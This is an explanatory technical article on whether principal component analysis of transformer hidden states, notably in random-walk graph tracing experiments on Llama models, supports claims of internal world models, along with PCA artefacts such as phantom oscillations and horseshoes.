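# Principal component analysis of transformer hidden states as evidence for world models

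## What are hidden states, principal components and world models?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that summarises data with many variables using the few directions along which the data vary most. Language model researchers apply it to hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text on the way to a prediction. Keeping only two directions lets them plot hidden states that have several thousand coordinates, and the plot sometimes resembles the structure behind the text. For example, in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B read a random walk over a grid of unrelated words, and the words' average hidden states came to form a grid too.

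Such pictures are relevant to a long-running dispute among researchers over whether language models only reproduce the statistics of text or also build an internal model of what the text describes, a "world model". To judge whether a plot supports either side, we need to know what is plotted and what a world model would be.

### How a transformer produces hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. It first replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding, from a table learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds its output to them.

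Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. At any depth the vector for token $t$ is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the output of a layer's attention heads, and $m$ is the output of a small neural network that processes each position separately. The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, or activation, of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. A final matrix converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

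Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays until a later layer cancels it, so a single hidden state can hold several kinds of information in different directions. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole space and the model's matrices to match would leave the predictions unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to look for meaningful directions than for meaningful coordinates, and PCA is one way to do so.

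Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position, and the current one, a weight $A_{t,s}$, and adds to the current hidden state a weighted sum of what it reads there:

$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, h_s$$

The attention weights determine where the information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how it writes it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

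Two kinds of attention head matter for the rest of this report. A previous-token head attends mostly to the position just before the current one. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the text "apple bird milk sand ... apple", a previous-token head adds information about "apple" to the hidden state at "bird". When "apple" appears again, an induction head in a later layer matches it to that information, attends to "bird", and copies it, making the model more likely to predict "bird" next.

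Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, the rule doesn't depend on their meaning. The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is causal in small models and, in that paper, mostly correlational in large ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds an intervention on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model above. Blocking the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt pattern matching about as much as removing those heads.

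Previous-token heads leave a trace of the preceding word in each word's hidden state, whether or not an induction head later uses it. Averages of hidden states will contain these traces too.

### How PCA works

The input to PCA is a table. For plots of word geometry each row is usually a class mean, the average hidden state over all recent occurrences of one word, so a grid of 16 words gives 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis: a review and recent developments*, set out the procedure in its general form. The researcher subtracts from each column its average, which moves the centre of the cloud to zero, and then factors the centred table $X^*$ by a singular value decomposition:

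$$X^* = U L A^{\top}$$

The columns of $A$ are the principal directions. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The product $UL$ contains the scores, which are each data row's positions along these directions and are used as the plot's coordinates. $L$ holds the singular values $l_1 \ge l_2 \ge \dots$, and component $k$ explains a share $l_k^2 / \sum_j l_j^2$ of the total variance.

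A model with only two numbers per hidden state is small enough to do by hand. Take four words:

| Word | Hidden state | After centring | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (8, 5) | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| bird | (6, 7) | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| car | (4, 1) | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| egg | (2, 3) | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |

The column averages are 5 and 4. Multiplying the transpose of the centred table by the table itself gives

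$$X^{*\top}X^* = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 12 \\ 12 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 32 and the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 8, without turning either. The principal directions are these two vectors scaled to length one. The first component accounts for 32/40, or 80%, of the variance, and the second for 8/40, or 20%. The score of "apple" on the first component is (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.83, and the other scores are calculated the same way. On the plot the words form a rectangle, with "apple" and "bird" at one end and "car" and "egg" at the other.

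A two-dimensional plot loses nothing here because there are only two components. Sixteen centred class means can have up to 15 components with nonzero variance, and the plot would show only two of them. The explained variance of those two is the share of the total spread that the plot keeps.

Whatever the hidden states are, the decomposition requires the columns of $A$ to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the columns of $U$. In the example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in activation space, which has one axis per number in the hidden state. The two columns of scores are perpendicular in node space, which has one axis per word, because the products of their matching entries, 4, −4, −4 and 4, add up to zero. So if a researcher finds one pattern in components one and two and another in components three and four of the same PCA, the right angle between them comes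 from the method and is not evidence that the model represents the two patterns separately.

The signs of the components are also arbitrary, so two programs may draw mirror images of the same plot. More importantly, PCA is mainly used to describe a dataset, not to test a hypothesis about it. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate it with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and the second for 16.7%, and they interpret the two as overall size and an aspect of shape. People choose such interpretations after looking at the directions, just as they do when they call a pattern in a plot of hidden states a grid.

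### How a probe differs from PCA

The usual alternative to PCA is to train a probe using labels for a chosen factor. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) train a linear classifier to predict the correct labels from the activations at one layer, while the network itself stays fixed. They compare such probes, which test whether information about the chosen factor is present at that layer, to thermometers. A probe can pick up a direction with very little variance, which PCA would rank low. However, PCA doesn't use the labels, so it cannot be fitted to them.

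When a probe is trained on labels, its accuracy depends on its own ability to learn them as well as on the hidden states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task, in which the experimenter assigns labels at random so that only the probe itself can learn them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something spurious.

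A probe can score well even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small classifier of handwritten digits before training it, the random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Any claim that a network has learned a representation therefore needs a comparison with the untrained network.

### What counts as a world model

"World model" has no agreed definition. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes the prevailing definition as internal representations that track objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. Many experiments aim to show only that a person can read the state of the world from the activations, which is a weaker claim. A stricter definition, also used in this literature, adds that the model must use that information in its own computation.

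*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes both senses precise enough to test. The paper splits a network into $f_1$, which turns the input $X$ into a representation $Z$, and $f_2$, which turns $Z$ into the output $Y$. In a transformer, $Z$ can be the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. The world $W$ is outside the network and produces the input through some process of observation $\alpha$. In the paper's opening example, a robot vacuum cleaner, $W$ is the living room, $X$ is the camera image, $Y$ is the signal to the motors, and the world model $M$ is the robot's place on a floor plan.

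$Z$ contains the world model if a simple function $g$ recovers from $Z$ the same simplified state that one would get by describing the world directly. If $\varphi$ is that direct description, then

$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must be simple, which for $g$ often means linear. Without this restriction, $g$ could do all the computation itself, and almost anything would meet the definition. Real networks are unlikely to satisfy the equality exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation and treat it as a world model that explains part of the behaviour. They also require more than good behaviour, because a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly and they see little use in calling it a model of the game.

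This weaker sense includes trivial cases, which two further conditions exclude. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. It is "emergent" if no equally simple function could compute it from the output, since otherwise the task would require the network to represent it.

The condition on learning is hard to meet because word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough map of the world. Li and colleagues raise this objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes can predict the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. These embeddings accounted for 50% to 59% of the variance in the coordinates, compared with 88% to 91% for the published probes on the Llama-2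 models. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which identify the particular place, did as well as a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B. The larger models still do better, but decoding alone does not show how much of their advantage comes from anything like a map.

The output condition is a problem for random walks on a grid. A model that does the task well assigns its probability to the neighbours of the current word. The average position of those neighbours is the word's own position, or close to it at the edges, so a linear function of the output can nearly recover the map.

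The stricter sense requires a link to the second half of the network. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if its state predicts some aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines the output entirely. They give the example of a neuron, in a network trained on Amazon reviews, whose activity followed the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers who found the neuron fixed it at zero, and positive ones when they fixed it at one. This world model was causal but not causally complete, because the neuron did not determine the next character. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which operate only for some kinds of input.

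Even a causal model in this sense represents only a state, not actions or their effects. The definition is therefore weaker than one that requires a model to track the rules by which states change.

Lepori and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it does not, even if a probe can easily decode it. A representation is "flexibly deployable" if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it.

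### Four claims that a plot may support

Someone who shows a PCA plot of hidden states that resembles a grid may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, since the model could still use a geometry that arises from simple copying.

1. The geometry is present in the activations. This is a claim about the data and about PCA, and it fails if the same procedure would draw a similar shape from hidden states without the structure.

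2. The geometry has a cause beyond local copying. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour on the graph, so previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with those of its neighbours. The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that this mixing is enough to produce the grid.

3. The model uses the geometry for its predictions. Only an intervention can show this: change the hidden states along the directions in question and see whether the output changes as the geometry implies.

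4. The geometry serves as a model of the world. Here the model would have to draw on the same structure for questions other than the next word, such as how to get from one place on the grid to another.

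## What does PCA show when a model reads a random walk on a graph?

Park and colleagues asked whether a language model changes how it represents a familiar word when the context gives that word a new role. In their example, a model that reads an announcement of a new product named "strawberry" should stop treating the word as the name of a fruit. To study this under controlled conditions, they placed words on a graph, which is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A word's role in the experiment depends only on which other words it is joined to.

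### The graph tracing task

The main graph is a grid of four rows and four columns. Park and colleagues filled it with everyday words in a random arrangement, so that words of related meaning would not end up side by side by design. The table shows their grid with rows and columns swapped, which leaves every word with the same neighbours:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | house | box | rock |
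| bird | milk | sand | math |
| car | plane | sun | code |
| egg | opera | mango | phone |

A random walk starts at one of the words and moves at each step to a random neighbour, up, down, left or right. The published example begins "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera". The model receives only this list, not the grid, and has to predict a word that could come next. After "opera" the valid answers are "egg", "plane" and "mango". Corner words have two neighbours, other border words have three, and the four middle words have four.

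The ring in the main plots has ten names of fruits and vegetables in random order. Its prompt is a series of random pairs of neighbours, such as "apple, banana" and then "orange, onion", rather than a walk. Only the step within a pair has to follow an edge of the graph, because the next pair can start anywhere on the ring. The third graph is a honeycomb of hexagons with 30 words.

Most of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues repeated them with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They note that the task resembles earlier studies in which people watched random walks over a graph of pictures, and brain scans then showed a structured representation of the graph.

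### From hidden states to a plot

The procedure for the grid has five steps:

1. Generate 16 prompts, each of which starts its walk at a different word.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the hidden states after one layer. For the main grid plot this is layer 26 of 32.
3. Take the last 50 tokens before the chosen context length, or all tokens if there are fewer. Sort their hidden states by word and average them, which gives the 16 class means.
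4. Run PCA on the 16 class means and keep each word's scores on the first two components.
5. Plot the 16 points and draw a line between every two words that are neighbours on the grid.

The batch of prompts ensures that every word has a class mean. On a long walk, a word's frequency is proportional to its number of neighbours, so a corner word fills on average 2 of every 48 positions, or about two in a window of 50. Some corners would be missing from a single window. Sixteen windows contain about 33 occurrences of each corner word and 67 of each word in the middle (own calculation).

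Each point in the plot is a class mean, which averages a word's hidden states over many positions and several prompts. The model never computes these means. At any one position, it has a hidden state for one occurrence of one word, after one particular predecessor. A grid of class means therefore shows that hidden states differ systematically from word to word, but it doesn't show that any later layer uses a word's position on the grid.

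PCA does not use the graph, but the experimenter uses it to draw the lines in the plot. These lines make it much easier to recognize a distorted grid.

Other people have reproduced the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* obtains it from the class means of the last 200 positions, again at layer 26 and after 1,400 tokens. jackransome also reports replicating the main finding in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* The accounts agree that the grid appears but disagree about what causes it.

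### What changes with context length and layer

Park and colleagues show the grid plot after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens, and the layout looks more like the grid as the context grows. For the ring, they compare 100 and 400 tokens at layers 1, 6, 16 and 26. In early layers, the words' ordinary meanings still influence the layout. "Apple" and "orange" are fairly close together at layer 6, but by about layer 26 they are on opposite sides of the circle, where the random order had put them. This opposition is more pronounced with 400 tokens than with 100.

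Plots of every second layer show the grid becoming clear in the deeper layers. The scale also grows. At layer 0 the points lie within about 0.6 of the centre on each axis, and at layer 30 the axes extend to about 15. Any measure based on raw distances will therefore differ greatly between these depths, even for layouts of the same shape.

The grid in the plot has wider spacing in the middle than near the border. Park and colleagues explain this by frequency, because the walk visits the four middle words more often. That may be right, but the uneven spacing could also follow from a theorem in the same paper, which links the components to the smoothest patterns on the graph. Along a row of four nodes, the smoothest non-constant pattern has values in proportion to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. The middle gap is 0.77 and the outer gaps are 0.54 (own calculation), so the same unevenness would appear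 even if every word were equally frequent.

The plots for the four other models involve more choices of layer and component. For the grid and the honeycomb, Park and colleagues use the last layer of each model. For the ring they use layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B, layer 10 in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.2-1B the ring is in components two and three rather than one and two. Park and colleagues later measure the ring's geometry at layer 10, which they describe as a layer "in which the ring is observed".

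They therefore appear to have looked for the ring and plotted it where they found it. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a ring exists somewhere in the model. It is weaker as a test, because choosing any two of the first three components in each of 32 layers gives 96 possible plots. This objection applies less to the grid result, because they used the last layer for all four models and the main model shows the grid across a range of deep layers.

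Another experiment used the days of the week, whose familiar order conflicts with the new ring. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth principal components.

### Dirichlet energy

A plot of two components leaves out the rest of the hidden state, and people can disagree about how grid-like it looks. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a number from the full class means, the Dirichlet energy. It adds up the squared distances between neighbours on the graph:

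$$E(H) = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{edges}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the class mean of word $i$. (Their formula counts each edge in both directions, which only doubles the result.) The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states.

The energy can also be low simply because the class means are close together. If all 16 were identical, which is the trivial solution, the energy would be zero, although the hidden states would hold no information about the graph. Even halving every distance cuts the energy to a quarter without changing the shape of the layout.

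Park and colleagues argue that the trivial solution did not occur, because the words are at distinct points in the plots and the model predicts well. This rules out a complete collapse, but words can all move closer together and still stay distinct, which lowers the energy for reasons unrelated to the graph.

The remedy is to divide by the total spread. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, who use the same task with a grid and a 16-word ring, define the normalised energy as

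$$E_{\text{norm}}(H) = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{edges}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_i d_i\, \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of word $i$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average of the class means, weighted by $d_i$. Shrinking or enlarging the whole layout now makes no difference. If all words coincide the value is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

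The four words from the earlier PCA example show how this works. Their hidden states were (8, 5) for "apple", (6, 7) for "bird", (4, 1) for "car" and (2, 3) for "egg", and their squared distances from the average add up to 40. Put them on a ring, so that each has two neighbours, and the denominator is 80. There are three possible rings:

| Order around the ring | Squared distances between neighbours | Normalised energy |
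|---|---|---|
| apple, bird, egg, car | 8 + 32 + 8 + 32 = 80 | 1.0 |
| apple, bird, car, egg | 8 + 40 + 8 + 40 = 96 | 1.2 |
| apple, car, bird, egg | 32 + 40 + 32 + 40 = 144 | 1.8 |

All three rows use the same hidden states and differ only in the graph. The ring that follows the sides of the rectangle has the lowest value. The three values average 4/3, the expected value when the hidden states are unrelated to the order of the words.

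### Reference values for a ring

A normalised energy of 0.5 or 0.8 is hard to interpret without reference values, which can be derived for a ring in a few lines (own calculation).

Start with unstructured vectors. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared distances of all $n$ vectors from their average. The squared distances between all pairs of vectors then add up to $nS$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the average pair has a squared distance of $2S/(n-1)$. If the vectors are unrelated to the ring, its $n$ edges are on average like any other pairs. Every word has two neighbours, which makes the denominator $2S$:

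$$E_{\text{norm}} \approx \frac{n \cdot 2S/(n-1)}{2S} = \frac{n}{n-1}$$

For 16 words this is 16/15, or about 1.07. With 4,096 independent random numbers in each vector, an actual draw would be very close to that value.

Now suppose that the words lie at equal distances around a perfect circle of radius $r$, in the right order. Neighbours are $360/n$ degrees apart, so their squared distance is $2r^2(1 - \cos(360°/n))$. There are $n$ edges, and the denominator is $2nr^2$:

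$$E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{n \cdot 2r^2\,(1-\cos(360°/n))}{2nr^2} = 1 - \cos(360°/n)$$

For 16 words the angle is 22.5 degrees and the value is about 0.076. No other layout gives a lower one.

| Words on the ring | Perfect circle | Unstructured random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 0.076 | 1.07 |

The value can exceed 1.07. It is 2 if the words alternate between two points around the ring, so that neighbours are always as far apart as possible.

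Real hidden states contain much besides the ring, so their energy should fall between the two reference values. If a perfect circle is added to unstructured random vectors, in its own two directions, and makes up a quarter of the total spread, the expected energy is 0.25 × 0.076 + 0.75 × 1.07, or about 0.82. The plot of the first two components would probably still show a ring, because the circle's share of the spread is all in two components while the random share is divided among 15. A clear ring is therefore compatible with an energy not far below the random value, since the plot shows only the directions of greatest variance and the energy depends on the whole hidden state.

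These reference values don't apply to the curves that Park and colleagues publish. The vertical axes are labelled "Normalized Dirichlet Energy", but the paper does not define the normalisation. It must differ from the one above, because that formula never gives less than 0.19 for their ring of ten words, and their axis for Llama-3.1-8B runs from 0.02 to 0.10.

An appendix repeats the analysis after centring the hidden states and dividing by their standard deviation, which excludes the trivial solution. Park and colleagues call the results similar but noisier. Judging by the plot axes, they also seem much weaker. For the grid in Llama-3.1-8B, the energy axis runs from 0.01 to 0.05 before standardising and from 0.09 to 0.13 after, so the energy could change by a factor of about five in the original version but only about 1.4 in the standardised one. For the ring, the standardised axis covers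 only 0.205 to 0.235. Neighbours do seem to move closer together relative to the overall spread, but much of the original fall in energy may have come from something else, such as all the words' hidden states becoming more alike.

### How accuracy rises with context

The outputs need a measure of their own. Rule-following accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words:

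$$\text{acc}_t = \sum_{w\,\in\,N(w_t)} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current word and $N(w_t)$ is the set of its neighbours. If the current word is "opera", the accuracy is the total probability the model gives to its neighbours "egg", "plane" and "mango". A model that has learned only which 16 words are in use, and spreads its probability evenly over them, would score about 0.20 on the grid (own calculation).

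The measure does not depend on how the model divides its probability among the neighbours. A model that puts all its probability on one word that followed "opera" earlier in the walk scores 1. A high score therefore shows that the model puts little probability on invalid steps, not that it represents every neighbour, let alone the shape of the grid.

Park and colleagues find that accuracy, plotted against context length on a logarithmic axis, rises slowly at first and then much faster. They fit two straight lines to the curve and call their intersection the transition point. It comes at about the 26th example for the 16-word grid and about the 13th for the ring of ten words. In the replication by *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, accuracy on the grid reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

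Park and colleagues also varied the size of the graph, up to 361 words on a grid and 1,000 on a ring. The transition comes later on larger graphs, and its position follows a power law in graph size. They suggest percolation as a possible explanation. In percolation, a graph that gains edges one at a time suddenly acquires a large connected part. The walk also reveals edges one at a time, so the model might improve sharply once it has seen enough of them to link most of the words. They call the analogy loose and say that testing it would require graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100.

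In all five models, the energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns the structure of the data before it makes valid predictions, and they conclude that the reorganised hidden states are what "allows the model to perform well". But the order of the two changes does not show that one causes the other. Both quantities depend on how much of the walk the model has read, and one could respond to less text than the other. Only an intervention on the geometry can show whether it affects accuracy. Park and colleagues made a first attempt by shifting hidden states along the leading components, which altered the predictions but did not fully control them.

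The timing is also a problem for their reading. If the energy reaches its minimum before the rapid rise, it does so within a few dozen tokens on the 16-word grid, yet the plots keep becoming more grid-like up to 1,400 tokens. Either the energy minimum does not mark when the model has learned the grid, or the clear picture at 1,400 tokens reflects something that develops after the predictions have improved.

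### The memorisation baselines

A model could also do the task by repeating what it has read. Park and colleagues consider this possibility under the name of the memorisation solution. They assume that such a model scores 1 if the relevant word has already appeared in the context and 0 if it has not. For a graph of $n$ words and a context of $l$ tokens, and with every word equally likely at every position, the probability that the word has appeared at least once is

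$$p_{\text{seen1}} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

A stricter version requires two appearances:

$$p_{\text{seen2}} = p_{\text{seen1}} - l \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1}$$

On a grid of 25 words, the one-shot baseline gives 0.64 after 25 tokens and 0.98 after 100. The two-shot baseline gives 0.26 and 0.91.

Park and colleagues compare the two curves with Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on this grid and on a ring of 50 words. Neither curve matches the model's slow and fast phases, so Park and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the results. On the honeycomb graphs of 48 to 286 words, the model is generally less accurate than both baselines, which they take as a hint that a different process may be involved.

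The obvious way to solve the task by copying is to recall pairs of adjacent words, as induction heads do. Any next word predicted this way is valid, because every pair of adjacent words in the prompt is an edge of the graph.

The baselines cover only an idealised form of this rule, in which a copier goes from complete ignorance to certainty after one or two exposures. Attention heads can respond gradually, so a model may give a little probability to a word that has followed the current word once and a lot to one that has followed it ten times. Suppose, for illustration, that after $k$ earlier occurrences of the current word a model gives the words that followed it a total probability of $k/(k+4)$, and has no other knowledge of the graph. On the 16-word grid, $k$ is on average about $l/16$, so accuracy would be roughly 0.14 after 10 tokens, 0.61 after 100 and 0.94 after 1,000 (own calculation).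 On a logarithmic axis, this curve also starts slowly and then climbs steeply, and the climb comes later on a larger graph. The number 4 is arbitrary and the curve is not fitted to Llama's results, but it shows that two phases and a transition that moves with the size of the graph are not enough to rule out copying.

The formulas also don't describe the prompts very well. Words on a random walk are not independent, since the walk often turns back. On the 25-word grid, the current word had also appeared two places earlier 31% of the time, whereas the one-shot formula gives 8% for a context of two tokens (own calculation). The ring prompts cause a different problem, because a word that earlier came second in its pair had a neighbour before it but a random word after it. A model that copies only what came next would gain nothing useful from that occurrence.

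The honeycomb result is not evidence against copying either. An ideal copier is hard to beat on this task, and a model that copies imperfectly should score below it.

Park and colleagues also argue, independently of the curves, that memorisation would not explain why the hidden states rearrange. The baselines do not explain this, since they describe only outputs. But copying by attention heads might, because these heads write what they copy into the hidden states.

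A better behavioural test is to ask the model for something that the prompt does not contain word for word. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses random walks on grids and asks the model for a word two steps away. The stated reason is that a model can solve the one-step task by copying an adjacent word. The paper also excludes every question whose answer appeared exactly two places before or after the starting word, since a model could copy that too.

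## When does PCA show structure that is not there, or hide structure that is?

PCA uses only the column averages and the covariances between columns. Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate the consequence in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* with three sets of points in a plane that have the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. The components fully describe the single cloud but miss that the dinosaur's points all lie on one curve.

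Dyer and Kording were commenting on Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which showed that smooth data have wave-shaped principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Plotted against each other, these components form arcs, circles and other regular figures. Such a figure in a plot of hidden states may therefore mean only that the states change gradually.

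### Why smooth data produce waves

Suppose the rows of the table have an order, like the hidden states at successive token positions. The scores on each component form an eigenvector of the matrix $X^*X^{*\top}$, which means that multiplying them by the matrix only rescales them. Each entry of this matrix measures how similar two rows are. If the hidden state changes gradually, this similarity depends mainly on the distance $d$ between the two positions, so we can write it as $c(d)$.

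The calculation is easiest when the $n$ positions form a circle, because no position is then at an end. Multiply the matrix by a wave with $k$ cycles:

$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+d)}{n} = \left[\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n}$$

The similarity is the same in both directions, so the sine terms cancel, leaving the original wave multiplied by the factor in brackets. The wave is therefore a principal component, and the factor determines its variance. When nearby positions are much more alike than distant ones, slow waves have the largest factors. A sine wave has the same factor as the cosine with the same number of cycles, so the first two components are a slow sine and a slow cosine. Plotting one against the other gives a circle, even though the derivation did not assume that the data follow a circular path.

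Konstantin (2012) demonstrated this in a blog post with 1,000 copies of a single random vector, each shifted by a random amount. The components were sines and cosines. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems on grids of any dimension whose statistics are the same everywhere. (This is not the Park of the graph tracing experiments.)

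A hidden state that drifts at random produces an equally regular curve. Imagine that at every token the model adds a new random vector to the hidden state, independent of all the previous ones. This is a random walk in activation space, not the walk over a graph of words. Let $D$ be the matrix that takes differences between successive rows, so that $DX = Z$, where $Z$ contains the random steps. In thousands of dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another and equally long, and $X^*X^{*\top}$ is then proportional to the pseudo-inverse of $D^{\top}D$. The eigenvectors of $D^{\top}D$ are waves with $k$ half-cycles from the first position to the last, and its eigenvalues are $4\sin^2(\pi k/2n)$. The variance along component $k$ is proportional to the inverse:

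$$\lambda_k \propto \frac{1}{4\sin^2(\pi k/2n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so component $k$ explains a share of about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ (own calculation).

| Component | Shape over time | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | half a cycle | 60.8% |
| 2 | one cycle | 15.2% |
| 3 | one and a half cycles | 6.8% |
| 4 | two cycles | 3.8% |

The first two components hold 76% of the variance of a high-dimensional random walk, even though the walk has no structure. Plotted against each other, they trace a parabola, because they follow $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, and $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Later pairs of components trace Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting two waves of different frequency against each other. According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, such curves puzzled a researcher who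 ran PCA on snapshots of a neural network's parameters during training, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) explained them in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Economists have a similar problem. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* of spurious relationships among large sets of time series that behave like random walks.

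Phantom waves have a recognisable pattern, in which each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) summarises this pattern because it bears on the paper's own results. Its network, trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, had embeddings of proton and neutron numbers that formed a helix in the first three components. Because numbers are ordered, their embeddings could follow a smooth path through activation space, which could easily look like a helix.

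Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons to think that the components are meaningful. First, the network keeps most of its accuracy when they delete all but the first few components. This shows that the network needs the information in those directions, but it is weak evidence for the helix, because directions with most of the variance would probably give the same result whatever shape the embeddings formed. The second reason is stronger. The embeddings also separate even numbers from odd ones, and smoothness cannot explain a pattern that alternates from each number to the next.

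### Small shifts in timing

A single signal can occupy several components if it reaches different parts of the data at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014) analyzed recordings of 832 neurons from two monkeys that had to compare two vibrations. It used a variant of PCA that separates the influences of stimulus, decision and time. Several components related to the monkeys' decisions resembled derivatives of one another.

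The later version, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, explains in an appendix why these components are probably artefacts. Suppose that every neuron $i$ follows the same signal $z(t)$ with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

The shifts add a second component, shaped like the derivative $z'$, to the one that would exist without them, and the next term of the expansion adds a third. If $z$ rises and falls once, its derivative is first positive and then negative, and plotting one against the other gives a closed loop. A reader might mistake this loop for a cycle in the brain's activity.

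The shifts in the monkey data arise because researchers record neurons in different sessions and then pool them. A language model computes all the numbers in a hidden state in the same pass, so it doesn't have this cause of shifts. But a change of topic might affect some directions of the hidden state a few tokens later than others, and PCA over token positions would then produce the same kind of extra component.

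### Why gradients bend into horseshoes

Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists have found that items with a simple order, such as sites at increasing altitude, form a horseshoe in the plot instead of a straight line. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed this effect in votes from the US House of Representatives. They calculated how often each pair of 401 members disagreed across 669 votes from 2005, then applied multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into coordinates. The two parties separated, and each formed its own horseshoe. PCA of the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

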